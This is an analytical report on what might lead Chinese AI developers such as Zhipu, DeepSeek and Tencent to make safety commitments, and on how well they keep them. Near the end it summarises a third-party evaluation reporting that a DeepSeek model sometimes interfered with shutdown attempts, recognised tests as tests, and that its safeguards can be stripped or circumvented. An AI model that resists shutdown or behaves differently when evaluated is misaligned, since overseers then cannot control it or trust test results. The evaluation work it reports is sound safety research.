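# What could bring Chinese AI developers into safety commitments

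## Who are the Chinese developers, and which benefits are closed to them?

Chinese companies build some of the world's most capable AI models, and many of them have made voluntary promises about safety. One joined an international pledge in Seoul in May 2024, and 17 signed a domestic pledge that December. Governments can encourage such promises by favouring signatories when they buy software, giving them access to scarce hardware, or sharing warnings about attacks with them. The US government has closed most of these benefits to Chinese firms, and it closed several more during 2026. The incentives that could still draw the firms into safety commitments depend on who they are, who pays them, and which benefits they can legally receive.

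### The firms

Eight developers matter most. Four are large internet companies for which AI is one business among several:

- Alibaba runs online marketplaces and a large cloud-computing business, and its shares trade publicly. It develops the Qwen models, gives many of them away, and sells the computing power to run them.
- Tencent, also a listed company, earns its money from games, advertising and payments, much of it around the messaging app WeChat. Its models carry the name Hunyuan.
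- ByteDance is private. Its founders, its staff and outside investors, many of them foreign, own it. Advertising on the video apps Douyin and TikTok pays for its AI work, including the assistant Doubao, which mainly serves users in China.
- Baidu, another listed company, lives mostly on search advertising and cloud services inside China, and develops the Ernie models.

The other four do little besides AI:

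- DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. It is now partly state-owned and has no conventional business model, according to Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai that July. Its valuation rests on its fame as a national champion and on the expectation that the state will stand behind it.
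- Moonshot makes the Kimi models and sells subscriptions and paid access to them. Alibaba is one of its backers.
- Zhipu, which also uses the name Z.AI, came out of Tsinghua University and sells its GLM models largely to Chinese businesses and public bodies. In January 2025 it ranked third by market share among China's business-facing providers of language models, according to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*.
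- MiniMax sells consumer apps, among them a companion chatbot and a video generator, and earns most of its revenue outside China.

Foreign customers matter to this group because Chinese ones pay so little. Graylin and colleagues report that people in China will pay for video generation, but that text and general-assistant services bring in hardly any domestic revenue. Foreign demand now drives the labs' growth and provides a rising share of their revenue. That finding comes from conversations at the conference, without figures for each firm, and dependence on foreign revenue probably varies a good deal. Tencent can fund its models from its games business for years. Moonshot and MiniMax have no such income, and DeepSeek seems to be counting on the state.

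State money also eases the pressure on other developers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House select committee on China, found that leading developers are bearing heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The committees want tighter limits on these firms, and their presentation of the evidence reflects that. But Graylin and colleagues, who favour engagement, also report that central and local governments are seeking shares in start-ups. Firms that plan to expand abroad often resist, because state ownership becomes a liability there. Founders who turn down state capital for that reason must value foreign markets.

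### Open-weight release

All eight firms have published at least some of their models in open-weight form. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and modify and run the model on their own machines. The training data may stay secret. With a closed model, the user sends each request to the developer's servers, and the developer can charge for it, monitor it or refuse it.

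Publishing the weights means giving up most of that control. The developer can still earn money by hosting the model for customers who do not want to run it themselves, or by attaching conditions to the licence. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. But the developer cannot recall the model, and the committee says that stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars of computing. A safety commitment from an open-weight developer therefore has to apply mostly before release, to testing and to the decision whether to publish at all.

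Open release also makes it harder to reward developers for safe conduct. Companies outside China can download the weights without a contract, so a foreign government has no obvious point at which to check whether the developer has signed a safety commitment. This may change. According to press reports in July 2026, which Graylin and colleagues discuss, the Chinese authorities were considering limits on overseas access to the most capable models. But lab leaders at the conference said they had felt no government pressure to close their weights.

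### What the US government has closed

US defence work is closed to all eight firms. The National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, the annual US defence law, forbids the use of "covered AI" in contracts with defence or intelligence agencies. The law firm Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* explains that this includes AI from DeepSeek and High-Flyer, from any company domiciled in China, and from companies on several government lists. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* adds that the Defense Department may neither acquire nor use such systems. In June 2026 Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were also on the Pentagon's list of companies that it considers supporters of the Chinese military, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD of aiding China's military* (2026).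 Being listed is not a formal sanction, but it bars companies from future Defense Department contracts, as Ynetnews' *Pentagon targets Alibaba, Baidu and BYD over alleged China military ties* (2026) notes.

Federal civilian contracts are less completely closed to Chinese developers. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The order also covers other vendors' products that contain DeepSeek's models, but private businesses and individuals can still use them, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The order names only DeepSeek and its affiliates. A ban on every Chinese model in federal systems was then still a bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, whose sponsor promoted it in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based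 DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Politics therefore does more than law to keep the other seven firms out of civilian contracts.

Chips are the benefit that the firms miss most. The US government bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. For less advanced chips such as Nvidia's H200, officials have reviewed applications case by case since 15 January 2026, where they previously presumed refusal. The conditions include certification that US supply is sufficient, third-party testing in the United States, and checks on the customer, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Chinese firms cannot avoid the controls by setting up a subsidiary abroad, because an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips go. That requirement dates from November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig,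 and the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security, restated it in May 2026 guidance (BIS (2026)).

Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese labs still trained their best models largely on top-end Nvidia hardware, which they got around export controls by renting through partners outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to restrict this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100,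 the standard training chip of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them, while frontier training takes thousands of chips. The rule adds up the capacity of linked sites, so operators cannot avoid it by splitting the work between them.

As of December 2026, this route is closing but still partly open. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The Commerce Department has also begun related enforcement. On 24 November it put a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba on its export blacklist over suspected chip diversion, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

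The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. They say Zhipu's next flagship could slip into 2027, and blame part of that delay on American labs' defences against distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers) rather than on chips.

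The barrier to security cooperation is harder to tie to a single rule. Such cooperation would mean early warning of attacks, shared test methods, or joint examination of a model before release. American agencies study Chinese models from the outside. For example, the House Homeland Security Committee reports that NIST, the US standards agency, rated Zhipu's newest model the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. The US government officially holds that Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Zhipu all help the Chinese military, so an agency seems unlikely to partner with any of them. Graylin and colleagues add that the United States has neither the official counterparts to run a technical arrangement with China nor a political coalition to sustain one.

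Zhipu is in the worst position of the eight. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put it and nine related companies on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive American technology only under licence. The department's stated reason was that the firms contributed to China's military modernisation through AI research (Federal Register, 2025). The licence requirement covers everything subject to US export rules, including ordinary equipment that other Chinese companies can buy freely, and officials review applications with a presumption of denial. A committee of several departments adds a company to the list by majority vote but can remove one only by unanimous vote.

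Zhipu replied that it had all the core technology it needed and that the listing would not significantly affect its business, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. A company would tell its customers that whether or not it was true, but Zhipu has kept releasing strong models and trained a version of one, GLM-5.2, on Huawei's chips.

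### When a benefit works as an inducement

An inducement is a benefit that a developer gets, or expects to get, because it makes or keeps a safety commitment. The "because" matters. Plenty of things are good for Chinese AI firms without giving them any reason to sign. Four questions help to sort the candidates:

1. Does the benefit reach the firm at all, given the law and the firm's business?
2. Can the giver withhold it from firms that do not sign?
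3. Is it worth more to the firm than the commitment costs?
4. What does it cost the giver, in money, security or anything else?

A little arithmetic connects the first three. Let b be the value of the benefit to the firm, c the cost of the commitment, p1 the chance of getting the benefit after signing, and p0 the chance of getting it without signing. A firm that signs can expect b × p1 − c. A firm that does not can expect b × p0. Signing pays only if

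b × (p1 − p0) > c.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benefit is worth 10 to a developer, which has a 0.6 chance of getting it if it signs and a 0.5 chance if it doesn't. The gain from signing is 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the benefit won't induce the developer to sign if it would lose more than 1 by doing so. Doubling the benefit to 20 raises the gain only to 2, while keeping the benefit at 10 and cutting the non-signer's chance to 0.1 raises it to 5. If signers and non-signers have the same chance, the gain is zero however large the benefit.

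Keeping a safety commitment takes staff, time and computing power, while signing one takes little effort, so developers rewarded only for signing may not follow through. The chip controls may also make commitments harder to keep. Several people at the Shanghai conference told Graylin and colleagues that labs short of computing power have fewer resources for testing and are more likely to cut corners. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but safety tests do compete with training and paying customers for the same machines.

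American restrictions currently look like a poor source of inducements because p1 and p0 look nearly the same for both Zhipu and DeepSeek, not because the firms place a low value on what they have lost. Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier developer to sign the Seoul pledge, and the US added it to the Entity List about eight months later. Nobody can know what would have happened had it not signed, but signing did not protect it. DeepSeek, which signed the domestic pledge, has so far stayed off the list for reasons that also have little to do with safety. According to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), a US government panel approved adding DeepSeek, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

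Removal from US lists could in principle work as an incentive. It was the request that Graylin and colleagues heard most often in Shanghai, and Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying against designations they consider unjustified. It is also easy to withhold, because the US government could grant it to one firm and refuse it to another. Graylin and colleagues propose a conditional, reversible pilot limited to a few non-sensitive firms, while acknowledging sceptics' objection that delisting hands over real capability in exchange for goodwill. But removing a firm from the Entity List would require every department on the committee to agree, and a developer considering a safety commitment today has little reason to expect that.

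## What have Chinese developers signed?

Chinese developers have signed two main safety pledges. Britain and South Korea announced one, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which operates under the guidance of the industry ministry, launched the other that December. A company that signs the Seoul commitments promises to decide in advance which risks would make it stop work on a model. The AIIA commitments contain no such promise, and many more Chinese companies have signed them.

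### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul text, available as an unofficial copy in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), covers general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. Signatories agree to assess a model's severe risks before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also agree to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless it is reduced, and to explain how they will keep their models below those thresholds and what they will do if a model reaches them. If they cannot reduce the risk enough, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

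Suppose a developer sets its threshold at a model that could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen, and its testers find before release that a new model can do this. The developer trains the model to refuse such requests and tests it again. If users can't easily get round the refusals, it may release the model. Otherwise, it has to find a better safeguard or withhold the model.

An open-weight developer gives up more under this promise than a closed one does. Users can strip the safeguards from published weights, so for some models the only protection may be to withhold the weights.

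Each signatory also agreed to publish a safety framework, a document setting out its thresholds and procedures, before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework may leave out details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. The other, more routine promises include red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses) by insiders and outsiders, protecting unreleased weights from theft, encouraging outsiders to report flaws, and helping users recognise AI-generated audio and images.

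Companies keep a good deal of discretion. They choose their own thresholds, with input from "home governments as appropriate", meaning the government of the country where the company is headquartered. A Chinese signatory would therefore consult Beijing, not London or Washington, and would share with Beijing any details too sensitive to publish. That makes the text easier for a Chinese company to accept than its origin suggests. A company could also argue that a model some months behind the leaders is not frontier AI. The text provides for no inspector, no penalty and no reward for signing.

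### Which Chinese companies signed in Seoul

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 original signatories, of which Zhipu was the only Chinese company. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the British government added two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, a start-up that specialises in open-source language models. It also added the American firms Nvidia and Magic, MLex (2025) reported. People still often describe Zhipu as the only Chinese signatory, although this is no longer true.

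The list seems not to have changed since. In June 2026 the official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), was still marked as last updated on 7 February 2025. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American non-profit that tests advanced models, also counts 16 original signatories and four later ones.

Three of the 20 signatories are Chinese. Of the eight Chinese developers that matter most, Zhipu and MiniMax have signed, while Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Baidu, DeepSeek and Moonshot have not.

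Sources disagree on whether Zhipu has published the framework it promised. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) records one as published, but a month later METR left Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI off its list of companies with published policies.

### Why Zhipu signed and the others did not

According to Singer, the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit because they saw that the pledge would need support from the world's second AI power. Singer does not name the companies or report their answers, and warns that the absence of other Chinese companies from the pledge did not necessarily mean they lacked interest. DeepSeek was still little known in May 2024, so the organisers may never have asked it.

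The direct evidence about Zhipu's motives is weak. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said in the UK government's announcement that artificial general intelligence brings a "crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety", but the other executives quoted there said similar things.

Zhang gave stronger evidence of his views in October 2025, when he signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) checked eight leading developers for signatories. It found a few employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but Zhang was the only corporate leader. Zhipu had been on the Entity List for nine months by then, so he is unlikely to have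 expected American favours in return. His signature suggests that he is genuinely worried about advanced AI, though signing required little of him and came 17 months after Seoul.

Other explanations for why Zhipu signed are guesswork. Academics at Tsinghua University, where Zhipu began, are active in international discussions of AI safety. One of them, Ya-Qin Zhang, welcomed the Seoul commitments in the British announcement. Zhipu's managers may have heard the case for the commitments early and from people they trusted, but there is no direct evidence that this persuaded them to sign.

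Zhipu may also have wanted the recognition. A start-up gains more than an established company from appearing on a list beside Google and OpenAI. All three Chinese signatories are start-ups. Alibaba and Tencent, which have both invested in Zhipu and MiniMax according to MLex, did not sign. But neither did DeepSeek or Moonshot, which are also start-ups.

The companies that did not sign the Seoul text may have disliked its content or its foreign origin. Singer suggests that one reason the later Chinese text has no red lines (thresholds a developer must not cross) is that they could have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI. The government was worried about the lasting effects of its pandemic-era crackdown on technology companies. Concern about red lines could equally have kept companies from signing the Seoul text.

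Singer notes that policy ideas last longer in China if people can trace them to Chinese roots. The government published a Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it joined the Bletchley Declaration, the statement that countries signed at Britain's first AI safety summit in November 2023. MiniMax and 01.AI also signed at home first, joining the AIIA commitments in December 2024 and the Seoul list by early February. The domestic pledge may have made the foreign one safer to sign, but it can't have been enough by itself, because 14 of the 17 companies that first signed at home have not joined the Seoul list. The approaching summit in Paris may also have mattered.

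Graylin and colleagues heard at the Shanghai conference in July 2026 that Chinese labs mostly treat safety as compliance with government rules, and find the existing rules burdensome. If that was already true in 2024, most companies had little reason to sign a foreign pledge that Beijing had not asked them to join. Zhipu would then be unusual, and a poor guide to what the others would do. None of these accounts mentions an offer to Zhipu in exchange for its signature, so its decision is not evidence that an inducement worked.

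### The domestic commitments

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, drafted the domestic text and published it through the AIIA. Seventeen companies endorsed it on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from a Beijing-based social enterprise that works on AI safety.

The signatories included seven of the eight main developers: Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, and ByteDance through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. Moonshot, the eighth, did not sign. The other ten signatories included 01.AI, Huawei, the image-recognition company SenseTime, and the state-owned operator China Mobile.

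The English version in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) has six clauses:

1. **Safety teams.** Each company names a leader responsible for safety and sets up a specialised team. It defines "realistic" risk baselines, manages risk throughout development and use, and takes "appropriate" safety measures when it releases open-source models.
2. **Testing.** Specialists red-team models before each release or update. For large models, the priorities are understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as medicine, finance and law.
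3. **Data.** The company looks for data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the training data. It also encrypts operational data and restricts access to it.
4. **Infrastructure.** The company regularly simulates attacks on the hardware and software that run its systems, and prepares a procedure for emergencies.
5. **Transparency.** The company discloses its safety measures and tells the public what a model can do, where its limits lie and what risks it may carry.
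6. **Research.** The company studies bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in robots and in agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), and shares its findings.

The wording is so close to the Seoul text in places that Singer thinks Seoul directly inspired it.

| | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Severe risks from the most advanced general-purpose models | Safety and security of AI models and systems in general |
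| Risk limits | Thresholds, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" baselines |
| If a model crosses the limit | Reduce the risk, or do not develop or deploy the model | No prescribed response |
| Testing | Internal and external red-teaming | Red-teaming by specialists before each release or update |
| Publication | A safety framework by February 2025 | Safety measures, abilities, limits and risks; no deadline |
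| Open-weight models | No separate clause | "Appropriate" safety measures |
| Security | Mainly protection of unreleased weights | Training data, user data, hardware and software |
| Research | Risks to society | Agents and robots, including bias and loss of control |
| Government input | Home government helps set thresholds, as appropriate | None mentioned |

The lack of red lines makes the biggest difference in practice. If a developer has signed only the AIIA commitments and its model could help a novice make a pathogen, it must have a safety team, test the model and tell the public about the risk. It can then release the model without breaking any clause. The "risk baselines" in the first clause come closest to thresholds. A company could choose to treat its own baseline as a reason to stop, but the text does not require it to.

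The Chinese text is stronger in other respects. It covers data and infrastructure in more detail and, unlike the Seoul text, directly addresses open-source release. The open-source clause matters for companies that publish their weights, although the word "appropriate" leaves them to decide what the duty requires.

Signing the AIIA text therefore restricts a developer less. If a foreign government or customer offered the same benefit to signatories of either text, Chinese companies would have good reason to choose the domestic one, and that government or customer would get no promise to hold back a dangerous model.

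The preamble also describes self-discipline as "key to earning the trust of the global community". The drafters evidently thought foreign opinion was worth mentioning, though companies may not have signed for that reason.

### What the alliance did next

Concordia AI reports that CAICT followed up by asking signatories to explain by 15 March 2025 how they were carrying out the commitments, including how their safety teams were structured and which datasets they used for safety tests. CAICT also encouraged them to share how they evaluated risk, and pointed to the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. The drafters evidently knew about the Western model of thresholds, even though they had left it out of the commitments.

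In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 examples of their practices, according to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance. The examples covered areas such as team structures, red-teaming methods, risk baselines and emergency procedures. By January 2026 the number of signatories had grown from 17 to 22. If all 18 disclosing companies were signatories, at least 13 of them were among the original 17, because at most five were newcomers. The International AI Safety Report 2026 still uses the older count of 17, according to China Daily (2026).

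Also in July 2025, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, CAICT and several research institutions presented a revised text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. Accounts of its status conflict. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) calls it a "second round of commitments" from which DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent". If so, China's best-known AI start-up had backed away from promises it made seven months earlier. On another reading, the document was only a plan for future work, and no company had yet had the chance to sign it.

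CAICT's own notice, which the Chinese security news site Secrss (2025) republished in full, doesn't completely support either account. It is more than a work plan, because it sets out seven commitments in the same form as the December text, most of them in nearly the same words. But it lists no signatories. It is written on behalf of the members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, whose founders, according to Concordia AI, are universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks, not commercial developers.

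The notice also says that CAICT will work with "signatory companies" on disclosure and testing to put the framework into practice. This probably means companies that had signed the original text, though it could mean companies that had signed the new one. CAICT's report six months later supports the first reading, since it counts signatories for the December commitments and mentions none for the framework. There was therefore probably no second round of signing, and DeepSeek's absence is not evidence that it withdrew.

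The revision was modest, and the framework still has no red lines. The new seventh clause promises international cooperation and public education about AI. The research clause now includes preventing the misuse of AI in high-risk settings, but it no longer mentions bias, discrimination or "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots. The last of these was the closest the original came to mentioning loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably steer or stop an AI system.

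The Chinese version of its preamble says that self-discipline helps to win the trust of society, while the English version says it helps to win the trust of "the international community". The drafters seem to have had two audiences in mind.

At the same conference, CAICT launched a separate initiative on open-source safety with the UN's industrial development agency, the British Standards Institution, Ant Group and others. According to City News Service's *Open source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025), it calls on AI developers worldwide to set safety standards, secure open-source infrastructure, encourage responsible use and cooperate internationally. These principles are general and include no criteria for when a developer should keep a model's weights private.

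CAICT's advice has since moved closer to the Seoul approach. Its January 2026 report tells companies to decide how much frontier risk they will accept, and cites OpenAI's rule that only models at medium risk or below may be deployed. It also proposes tests and work with third parties to check that companies' disclosures are true. Signing the AIIA commitments does not oblige a company to follow this guidance. But the guidance suggests that the people who would probably draft a Chinese pledge might now consider including thresholds.

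The alliance's most recent pledge is a set of agent-safety commitments that thirteen Chinese companies signed in early February 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, which does not name the companies or give the terms. SESEC (2026), a European standards office in China, does not mention the pledge in its account of the alliance's plenary on 3 February, although it lists stronger industry self-discipline among the priorities for the year. The alliance had 1,439 member organisations by then, so even the 22 signatories of the main commitments are a small fraction of its membership.

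The agent pledge came just before Chinese authorities issued a series of security warnings prompted by OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. The alliance has since focused on the cloud companies that host such agents, collecting examples of good practice from them and testing their security.

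## Have the signatories kept their promises?

Until autumn 2026, Chinese developers published too little for outsiders to check most of their promises. Several have since begun to publish test results, weaken their models' dangerous abilities before release, or withhold some model weights. These companies are not always the ones that had promised the most.

### The record up to September 2026

SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, made the broadest count. It reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine Chinese companies: the eight main developers and StepFun, another start-up. It found a published safety result for the specific model in 31 cases, or 3.6%, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Only nine models had such a result at or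 before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure at all for 813 models. The remaining 13 presumably came with some safety information but no result for that model.

These figures measure only what companies publish, so a company that tested every model and kept the results private would look the same as one that tested nothing. Some testing does happen outside the companies' own disclosures. CAICT has run a safety benchmark since April 2024, and the AIIA helps recruit companies for it, according to ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI.

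The count is also only a rough guide to whether companies kept their pledges. It starts almost four years before the AIIA commitments existed, and it includes Moonshot, which has signed neither pledge. It also counts a minor variant the same as a flagship model. The nine companies average about 95 releases each, and few of those can have been frontier models. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, so they probably apply to only a handful of Zhipu's and MiniMax's releases, which the published totals don't list separately.

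The AIIA commitments cover ordinary releases. They don't require companies to publish red-teaming results, so a company could keep its promise to red-team without disclosing anything. But the promise to tell the public about a model's risks is hard to reconcile with 813 releases without any disclosure, even if many of them came before the pledge.

Signatories have told the AIIA more about their procedures than they have the public about their models. The practices that 18 companies disclosed in July 2025 suggest most signatories had safety teams and test methods of some kind. But an account of how a company red-teams does not show how any particular model performed, and companies are unlikely to volunteer their failures.

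### The missing Seoul frameworks

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they set a deadline for publishing a safety framework. In 2025, AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled their commitments and described compliance elsewhere as patchy.

MiniMax and 01.AI signed too late to have much chance of meeting the deadline, but it is harder to excuse that neither was on METR's list months later.

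Sources disagree about Zhipu's framework, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) may explain why. It placed Zhipu among companies whose safety frameworks had major gaps. Zhipu may have published something that one organisation counts as a framework and another doesn't. Either way, it had probably not delivered everything it promised in Seoul.

Western signatories have fallen short too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies: DeepSeek, the American firm xAI and the French firm Mistral, which came last. xAI and Mistral had signed in Seoul, but DeepSeek had not. Whether a company signed in Seoul is therefore a weak guide to its conduct, wherever it is based.

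### What changed in autumn 2026

Zhipu acted first. It carried out security reviews of its GLM-5.3 model and then released the weights in stages, according to Thorbecke's Bloomberg opinion column *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Staging matters because a developer can't recall published weights. The staged release also appeared in a headline of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* on 10 September.

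Other companies followed within weeks. The same newsletter reported a new safety department at ByteDance in mid-October, and limits on the hacking abilities of Moonshot's Kimi models at the end of the month. Thorbecke adds that Alibaba put new guardrails on its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep a model closed.

Tencent's disclosure went furthest. The company launched its Hy4 model on 4 November and promised the weights and system cards "in the coming days" (Tencent, 2026). The main card is 81 pages long and includes evaluations of frontier risks by independent third parties. According to Thorbecke, no major Chinese AI company had published such outside evaluations before. Tencent also limited the cybersecurity material in Hy4's training data to make the model less useful to attackers, Chang (2026) reports in *Tencent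 launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety*. Unlike a filter on Tencent's servers, that protection remains when someone downloads the weights, though a determined user could train the missing knowledge back in.

DeepSeek paid Concordia AI for an outside evaluation of one model, V4 Pro 0813, and the results were published on 26 November. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) sets out the terms. Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. The two agreed the fee in advance, and it did not depend on the outcome. These are good terms for a commissioned study, although an evaluator that hopes for more work still has some reason to please its client.

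The evaluators tested the model with and without additional guardrails, and compared it with its predecessor and with models from Zhipu, Moonshot and OpenAI. They found that its dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas they examined. It could help a user find and exploit software vulnerabilities, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In tests for loss of control, it showed limited ability to act covertly or copy itself, but it sometimes interfered with attempts to shut it down, more often without the additional guardrails.

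When testers tried hard to get around the model's safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, but people who download the weights don't get those guardrails. Concordia AI also warns that the model often recognised some of the standard tests as tests, so it may behave differently elsewhere.

The published results were unflattering enough to make the claim of independence believable, but they appeared late. "0813" probably refers to 13 August, in which case people had by then been using this version for more than three months. Tencent also published its card after launching Hy4, though only days later. By SemiAnalysis's measure, neither company published its results at or before launch.

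### DeepSeek's release policy

On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing what it calls systemic risk. The company reaffirms its commitment to open weights in the document and treats safety as a question of which models to release, in what form and under what conditions, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The process has five main steps:

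1. DeepSeek separates two kinds of release. One is a hosted service, which people use through its website or its API (the connection through which other companies' software calls the model). The other is publication of the weights. Each needs its own approval, so a model that passes for hosted use does not automatically pass for download.
2. It tests the model in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The tests cover what the model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the safeguards work, according to the news site 凤凰网's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026). DeepSeek tests any model that it might publish without the safeguards that run on its servers, because downloaders won't have them.
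3. It compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading closed ones. It does this separately for each area, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains, so a model with modest overall scores can still get a high rating for, say, hacking.
4. It assigns a level in each area. L1 means weaker than the best open-weight model. L2 means at least as strong as the best open-weight model but weaker than the leading closed ones. L3 means at least as strong as the leading closed models.
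5. It applies the conditions for that level. An L1 model can go out after standard safety checks. For L2, DeepSeek must also compare the remaining risk with its red lines, put safeguards in place, consider a phased release, and get approval from its ethics committee. It may publish the weights of an L3 model only if the analysis finds a margin of safety below the red lines and the company records that finding internally.

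If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, 凤凰网 reports.

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee can invite outside experts, according to 刘 (2026), *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*. DeepSeek also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of those that manage releases, but the committee includes people whose work depends on releasing products.

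Suppose, for example, that testers score hacking ability out of 100, and the best open-weight model gets 60 and the best closed one 80. A DeepSeek model that scores 55 is L1, one that scores 70 is L2, and one that scores 85 is L3. If a competitor then publishes the weights of a model that scores 75, the DeepSeek model with 70 falls from L2 to L1, although it is as dangerous as before.

There is a reasonable argument for this, since an attacker who can already download the stronger model gains little from the weaker one. But it also means the least careful open-weight developer can lower DeepSeek's standard. The comparison with red lines, which is based on the danger itself instead of on other companies' models, only becomes mandatory at L2.

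The policy would probably have made little difference to V4 Pro 0813. If DeepSeek's own comparisons had matched Concordia AI's, the model would have been L1 in every area. DeepSeek has therefore accepted a rule that may constrain it little for now, but that could change soon. In September it released V4.1-Flash, which narrowly beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a test of coding and agentic work, according to *DeepSeek Ships V4.1-Flash, Enflame Goes Public, and Anthropic's New Accusation* (Peng, 2026). That test doesn't measure hacking, but a successor could plausibly reach L2 or L3 for cyberattacks.

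Outsiders will struggle to check those decisions. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement rather than numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins, ChinaTechNews reports. It has promised that future model cards will state which risks it evaluated and why it decided to publish. 刘 doubts that companies in such a competitive industry will strictly enforce their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests. The first good test will be whether DeepSeek withholds a model it could profitably publish.

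Even so, the policy comes closer to meeting the Seoul commitments than anything METR or AI Frontiers credited to the three Chinese signatories. It sets thresholds, though relative ones, and explains what happens when a model reaches them. But the remedies 凤凰网 lists concern release, whereas Seoul signatories also promise to stop development if they can't reduce a severe risk enough.

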